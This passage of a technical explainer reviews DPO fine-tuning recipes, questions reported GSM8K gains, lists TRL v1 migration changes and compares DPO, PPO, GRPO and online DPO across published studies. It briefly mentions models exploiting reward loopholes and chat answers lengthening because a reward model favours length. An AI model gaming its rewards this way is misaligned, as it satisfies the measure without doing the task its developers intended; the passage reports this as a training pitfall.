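| Pairs per update | 12 | 8 as printed, 64 in Schmid's run |
| Updates | about 917 | about 710 as printed, 90 in Schmid's run |

The learning rate is now 40 times smaller than the 2e-4 Schmid used for SFT, in line with the rule he cites in both guides. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* page recommends the same rate for DPO with LoRA.

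The printed configuration differs from the one Schmid ran. It processes one pair at a time and updates the weights after every eight pairs, to fit on a 24 GB card. His run, which took about an hour on an H100, used batches of eight and updated the weights after every eight batches, or 64 pairs. The learning rate is the same in both, but the printed configuration makes about eight times as many updates, each based on fewer pairs. Setting `gradient_accumulation_steps` to 64 on the smaller card gives the same number of pairs per update as Schmid's run.

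The low adapter rank is also slightly misleading, because the configuration trains the model's full embedding and output layers too. These add about a billion weights to the adapter's 42 million. Schmid trains them because the base model never learned the special markers in Llama's chat format. This matters most for SFT, and DPO starts from a model that has already been through SFT, so someone short of memory could try freezing these layers during DPO.

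### Did accuracy rise by five points or one?

Schmid reports that the DPO model scored 59% on GSM8K, "a 5% improvement from our SFT model". This implies that the SFT model scored 54%, but that baseline is uncertain, based on his two guides.

DPO started from the Spectrum checkpoint. The evaluation command in the SFT guide specifies the same checkpoint, and Schmid reports the result as 54%. But in his notes on the experiments, he reports 58% for Spectrum and says this is 4% higher than QLoRA, which puts QLoRA at 54%. The guide uses QLoRA as its main example, so the 54% may well be the QLoRA model's score. If so, DPO improved the score by one percentage point rather than five.

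| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| QLoRA SFT, one epoch | 54% |
| Spectrum SFT, one epoch (where DPO started) | 54% or 58% |
| Spectrum SFT, three epochs | 60% |
| DPO with QLoRA | 59% |
| Best DPO run | 62% |

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, so each score has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points. The margin for the difference between two scores is about 3.8 points, assuming the scores are independent. A rise from 54% to 59% would therefore probably be real, but one from 58% to 59% could easily be chance.

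The two evaluations also used slightly different settings. For the DPO model, Schmid allowed a longer maximum length and more retries, and set a time limit for each request. These changes may have had no effect. The scoring method could matter more, because the evaluation software gives two scores for this task and Schmid doesn't say which he reports. One accepts the last number in the text, while the stricter one requires the phrase "The answer is" before the number. A model could improve on the stricter score just by learning to state its answers more consistently, without getting better at maths.

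More SFT did about as well as DPO. Three epochs of SFT with Spectrum reached 60%, one point above the DPO model. Schmid's best DPO run reached 62%, in experiments that included multi-GPU and full-model training. That two-point lead is within the margin of error, and picking the best of several runs by test score tends to overstate it. Pang and colleagues found the same pattern for plain DPO on a much larger model.

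Three epochs of SFT followed by DPO might work better than either alone. In the study of maths agents, the best model had three epochs of SFT before several rounds of DPO. It scored 83.9% on GSM8K, against 80.6% for a model that had only one epoch of SFT first. Schmid doesn't report results for DPO starting from his three-epoch checkpoint.

All of these scores are low for a model of this kind. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 model, trained from the same Llama base with SFT and then DPO, scores 84.3% on GSM8K, according to *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B DPO*, a hosting company's summary. Schmid gives no score for the base model or for Meta's instruction-tuned version, so readers also can't tell how much the SFT stage contributed.

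Anyone repeating the recipe can avoid the baseline problem by testing the starting checkpoint and the DPO model with the same command and saving the answer to each question. Both models answer the same questions, so counting the questions that only one model gets right is more precise than comparing two percentages. A run with extra SFT instead of DPO would show whether DPO improves the model more than further SFT does.

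### Running the scripts on TRL v1

Hugging Face released version 1 of its training library in March 2026. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announcement places DPO among the stable methods and explains that the developers had spread the breaking changes over the earlier 0.x releases. The simplest way to rerun the 2025 guide is to install the versions Schmid lists, including TRL 0.13.0. Moving to version 1 requires these changes:

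| In Schmid's scripts | In TRL v1 | Guide affected |
|---|---|---|
| Beta and length limits passed to `DPOTrainer` | Set them in `DPOConfig` | 2024 |
| `tokenizer` | `processing_class` | 2024 |
| `max_prompt_length` | Remove it and filter out long prompts beforehand | both |
| Truncation that keeps the end | Only `keep_start` is supported | both |
| `warmup_ratio` | Remove it or use `warmup_steps` | both |

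Removing `warmup_ratio` from the 2025 script changes nothing, because the script's constant learning-rate schedule ignores it. The 2024 script uses it to raise the learning rate gradually over the first 10% of training, so `warmup_steps` should be about 92 in that script.

The change to truncation matters most. Older versions by default cut an overlong example from the beginning, removing part of the prompt, whereas version 1 cuts from the end, removing part of the answer. A maths solution has its final number there, and without it the correct and incorrect solutions may look equally good. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for the older versions recommended filtering out long prompts. With version 1 it is safer to filter out any pair in which the prompt and either answer together exceed `max_length`. That limit now defaults to 1,024 tokens, below the 1,512 and 1,536 in Schmid's guides, so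 it needs to be set explicitly.

Setting `loss_type` to `["sigmoid", "sft"]` adds the SFT term that Pang and colleagues used, and `loss_weights` controls the balance between the two losses. These settings replace the older `rpo_alpha`.

The learning rates on Hugging Face's pages range from 5e-6 to about 1e-5 for adapters and from 5e-7 to 1e-6 for training the full model. Schmid's 2025 rate fits this advice, and 5e-6 is also a safer starting rate for the 2024 script.

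## When to use DPO and when to use online reinforcement learning

PPO had outperformed DPO in comparisons by two research groups before Schmid wrote in January 2025 that DPO "achieves comparable results" to PPO. Later studies suggest that DPO's weaker results come less from its loss than from training on a fixed dataset. When the model keeps generating new answers during training, DPO can do about as well as online reinforcement learning.

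### DPO against PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a weakness of DPO with a toy example. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the only pair in the dataset marks A as better than B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Policy that PPO would reach | 100% | 0% | 0% |

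The DPO loss compares only A and B, so it is at its minimum whenever B has no probability and A has some, even if most of the probability goes to C. PPO also penalises drift from the reference model in any answer the policy generates, and this penalty is infinite if the reference model gives that answer zero probability. Real language models give no answer a probability of exactly zero, so this extreme case of likelihood displacement shows what the loss allows rather than what usually happens.

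Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on real tasks. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers and a reward model or a set of program tests labels them.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers (SafeRLHF, 7B model) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Easiest programming problems (APPS, 34B) | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
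| Hardest programming problems (APPS, 34B) | 3.9% | not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Contest problems (CodeContests, 34B) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its answers were less helpful. On APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, and test cases separated correct programs from incorrect ones, much as Schmid's regex does for maths. DPO training on these programs left the 34-billion-parameter model slightly worse than SFT, while PPO more than doubled the model's score on the hardest problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO didn't beat SFT either.

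The 0% on CodeContests shows that DPO can fail badly, but it is a poor measure of the usual gap between DPO and PPO because the run had collapsed and the model was writing meaningless code. PPO also failed at first. With a small batch size, it solved only 18.0% of the easiest APPS problems, less than half as many as the SFT model. Larger batches and two other changes raised this to 44.4%. The study therefore contradicts Schmid's claim about results but supports his claim that PPO is hard to get right.

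In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on five datasets. PPO had the higher average score on all five, with an average lead of 0.7 points. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3.

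The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. UltraFeedback, the dataset in Schmid's 2024 guide, produced the highest average. Replacing DPO with PPO on UltraFeedback added 1.2 points. Anyone with a weaker dataset would probably gain more by improving it than by switching to PPO.

Ivison and colleagues used the same labelled data for DPO and PPO, but with PPO the model also learned from answers it wrote during training. PPO's lead could therefore come from the algorithm or from those answers.

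### How GRPO works

Newer comparisons often replace PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO has no critic. It judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to a prompt, often eight.
2. A rule or a reward model scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The result is called the advantage. The original version also divides it by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
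4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As in PPO, a limit called clipping keeps any one update from changing the model too much. The original version also penalises drift from the reference model.

The updated model then writes the next group. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Schmid's DPO script also skips problems where the answers are all correct or all wrong.

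### Fixed or fresh answers

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of using fresh answers from the effect of the training algorithm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied only how often they replaced the model generating the answers with the current one. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the answers, as in Schmid's 2025 guide. In online DPO, they updated the generating model after every training step, and in semi-online DPO, after a fixed number of steps.

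Separate models were trained for maths and chat. During training, an automatic check of the final answer scored the maths responses, and a reward model scored the chat responses. For the chat scores below, the judge was GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o on Arena-Hard.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
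| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh answers raised maths scores by about five points, whichever algorithm was used. The differences between the last four maths scores are within the margin of error. Online DPO scored highest on one chat benchmark and GRPO on the other. These results are the best evidence in favour of DPO, although they come from a single starting model.

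The result for 100 steps is useful to anyone following Schmid's 2025 guide. Semi-online DPO is identical to offline DPO until the first refresh, and Schmid's run ended after 90 updates, before a refresh at 100 steps would have happened. The natural next step is to have the trained model generate new pairs and then train it on them, which Pang and colleagues also found helpful.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO training could suddenly diverge, and that raising AdamW's epsilon made this less common. On maths, answers could become very short and less accurate if the reference model stayed fixed. On chat, answers grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher. Adding an SFT term did not help, probably because the chosen answers were losing little probability without it.

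Li (2026) found in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that the ranking of methods depends on model size. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems, using fixed pairs of each model's own answers for DPO.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| 7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | not run |

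GRPO led DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but not at 0.5 billion. Two variants of GRPO scored much lower on the 1.5B model, at 39.6% and 5.2%. At 7 billion parameters, the size closest to Schmid's model, DPO clearly beat SFT, unlike in the tests by Pang and colleagues.

Much of GRPO's lead may come from answer formatting. On the harder MATH benchmark, five methods at 1.5B, including GRPO and SFT, scored within 0.54 points of each other. On GSM8K, the untrained 3B model scored 62.9% when the scoring accepted answers in any format and 10.7% when it required a specific format.

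### Schmid's own GRPO tutorial

A week after his second DPO guide, Schmid published *Mini-R1* (2025), a GRPO tutorial. He wanted to reproduce on a small scale how an early version of DeepSeek-R1 learned to re-examine its own reasoning. The task is Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 16, 39 and 55 and the target is 78, one solution is 55 − 16 + 39.

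Schmid trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with eight answers per puzzle and two rewards. An answer earns one point for putting its reasoning and its final equation inside the required tags, and another if the equation uses every number exactly once and reaches the target.

Schmid's first runs became unstable after about 150 steps. He halved the learning rate to 5e-7 and cut beta, which here sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model, from 0.04 to 0.001. He reports changing both, so it's unclear which one helped. Lowering beta is the less obvious fix because it lets the model drift further.

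The model learned the format within about 50 steps. It solved around 25% of the puzzles at step 100, 40% at step 200 and 50% at step 450. By step 200 it had begun to reason less in words and more like a computer program, trying one combination after another. Schmid suggests this may be because the model is too small, the rewards have loopholes, or trying combinations is the most effective way to solve Countdown.

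Training took about six hours on four H100s, or 24 GPU-hours, compared with about one for the 2025 DPO run. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the two algorithms, because the models and tasks differ. The DPO figure also excludes the time needed to generate 20,000 maths solutions beforehand, whereas the GRPO figure includes generating answers, which happens during training. The success rates don't allow a fair comparison either, because Schmid didn't train a DPO model on Countdown.

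The difference matters most to people with one small GPU. On a single L4 card, one GRPO step took more than 20 minutes, even with QLoRA and only two answers per puzzle. At that speed, 450 steps would take more than six days.

### Recipes that use both

Developers can use both methods. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. It used the same order for its next models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the last stage brought further gains.

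In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether the DPO stage is still worth including. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without DPO and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

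Combining DPO and reinforcement learning did best, though each score comes from a single evaluation run. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, DPO alone scored 75.1 and reinforcement learning alone scored 70.7. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, reinforcement learning raised the score from 77.9 to 82.8, while DPO lowered it to 75.9.

The pairs for Olmo 3 complicate Schmid's argument for using the model's own answers. A strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a very weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. In an earlier test, SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Answers from other models can therefore work well if the difference in quality is large. Differences in style, which are a risk with the Orca DPO pairs, may also be smaller here because both models come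 from the same family.

For the final stage, Ettinger and colleagues used a modified GRPO. They removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model and stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, because that division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. When one of eight answers is correct, dividing raises that answer's advantage from 0.88 to 2.65. When four are correct, each correct answer's advantage rises only from 0.5 to 1.

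Reinforcement learning used far more compute than DPO. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a full search for the best DPO learning rate took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the team later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Generating answers used about five times as much compute as updating the model.

Researchers still use this sequence. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, trained Olmo 3 models with SFT, DPO and GRPO. But Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all come from one institute, and Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent projects to build reasoning models skip preference training.

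Software support has also moved away from PPO. Hugging Face counts DPO and GRPO among the stable methods in version 1 of TRL, while the trainer list in the *TRL* documentation marks PPO and online DPO as experimental. The experimental label means the code may change without the usual guarantees, not that the methods work badly.

### Choosing a method

If people's preferences are the only guide to quality, offline DPO is a sensible start. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO adds little on average, and collecting better pairs is likely to help more. A good reward model allows further improvement by labeling new answers after each round of DPO. The chat results from Lanchantin and colleagues suggest large gains from this, but it's important to check that the answers aren't just getting longer.

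If a program can check the answers, generating fresh ones during training is worth the extra compute. GRPO is the easiest fully online option in TRL. Repeated rounds of DPO are a good alternative because they need only the stable DPO trainer and a script that builds preference pairs. They may not be enough for difficult programming tasks, where PPO clearly beat iterative DPO in tests by Xu and colleagues.

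Some rewards come from running the model's output in the real world. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model on benchmark results from real machines and argues that this requires an online method rather than DPO. The argument holds for offline DPO, but online DPO could also use such results by pairing faster programs with slower ones.

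With only one GPU, DPO is usually the practical choice. Li's results also suggest that GRPO may not improve very small models enough to justify the extra compute. For code, another option is reinforcement learning on old programs whose test results are already known. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six models of up to 7 billion parameters this way on one A100 GPU. Each took between 35 minutes and six and a half hours. Most of the models improved, but long training could ruin them. The smallest performed best after four epochs and solved nothing by the seventh, which is a good reason to test the model after every epoch.

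The choice also depends on how often the model already succeeds. If it almost never solves a problem, it can learn little from GRPO or from DPO on its own answers, because nearly every group of answers is entirely wrong. It first needs examples from elsewhere, through SFT or through DPO on a stronger model's answers, as with Olmo 3. Online training becomes more useful once some attempts succeed.
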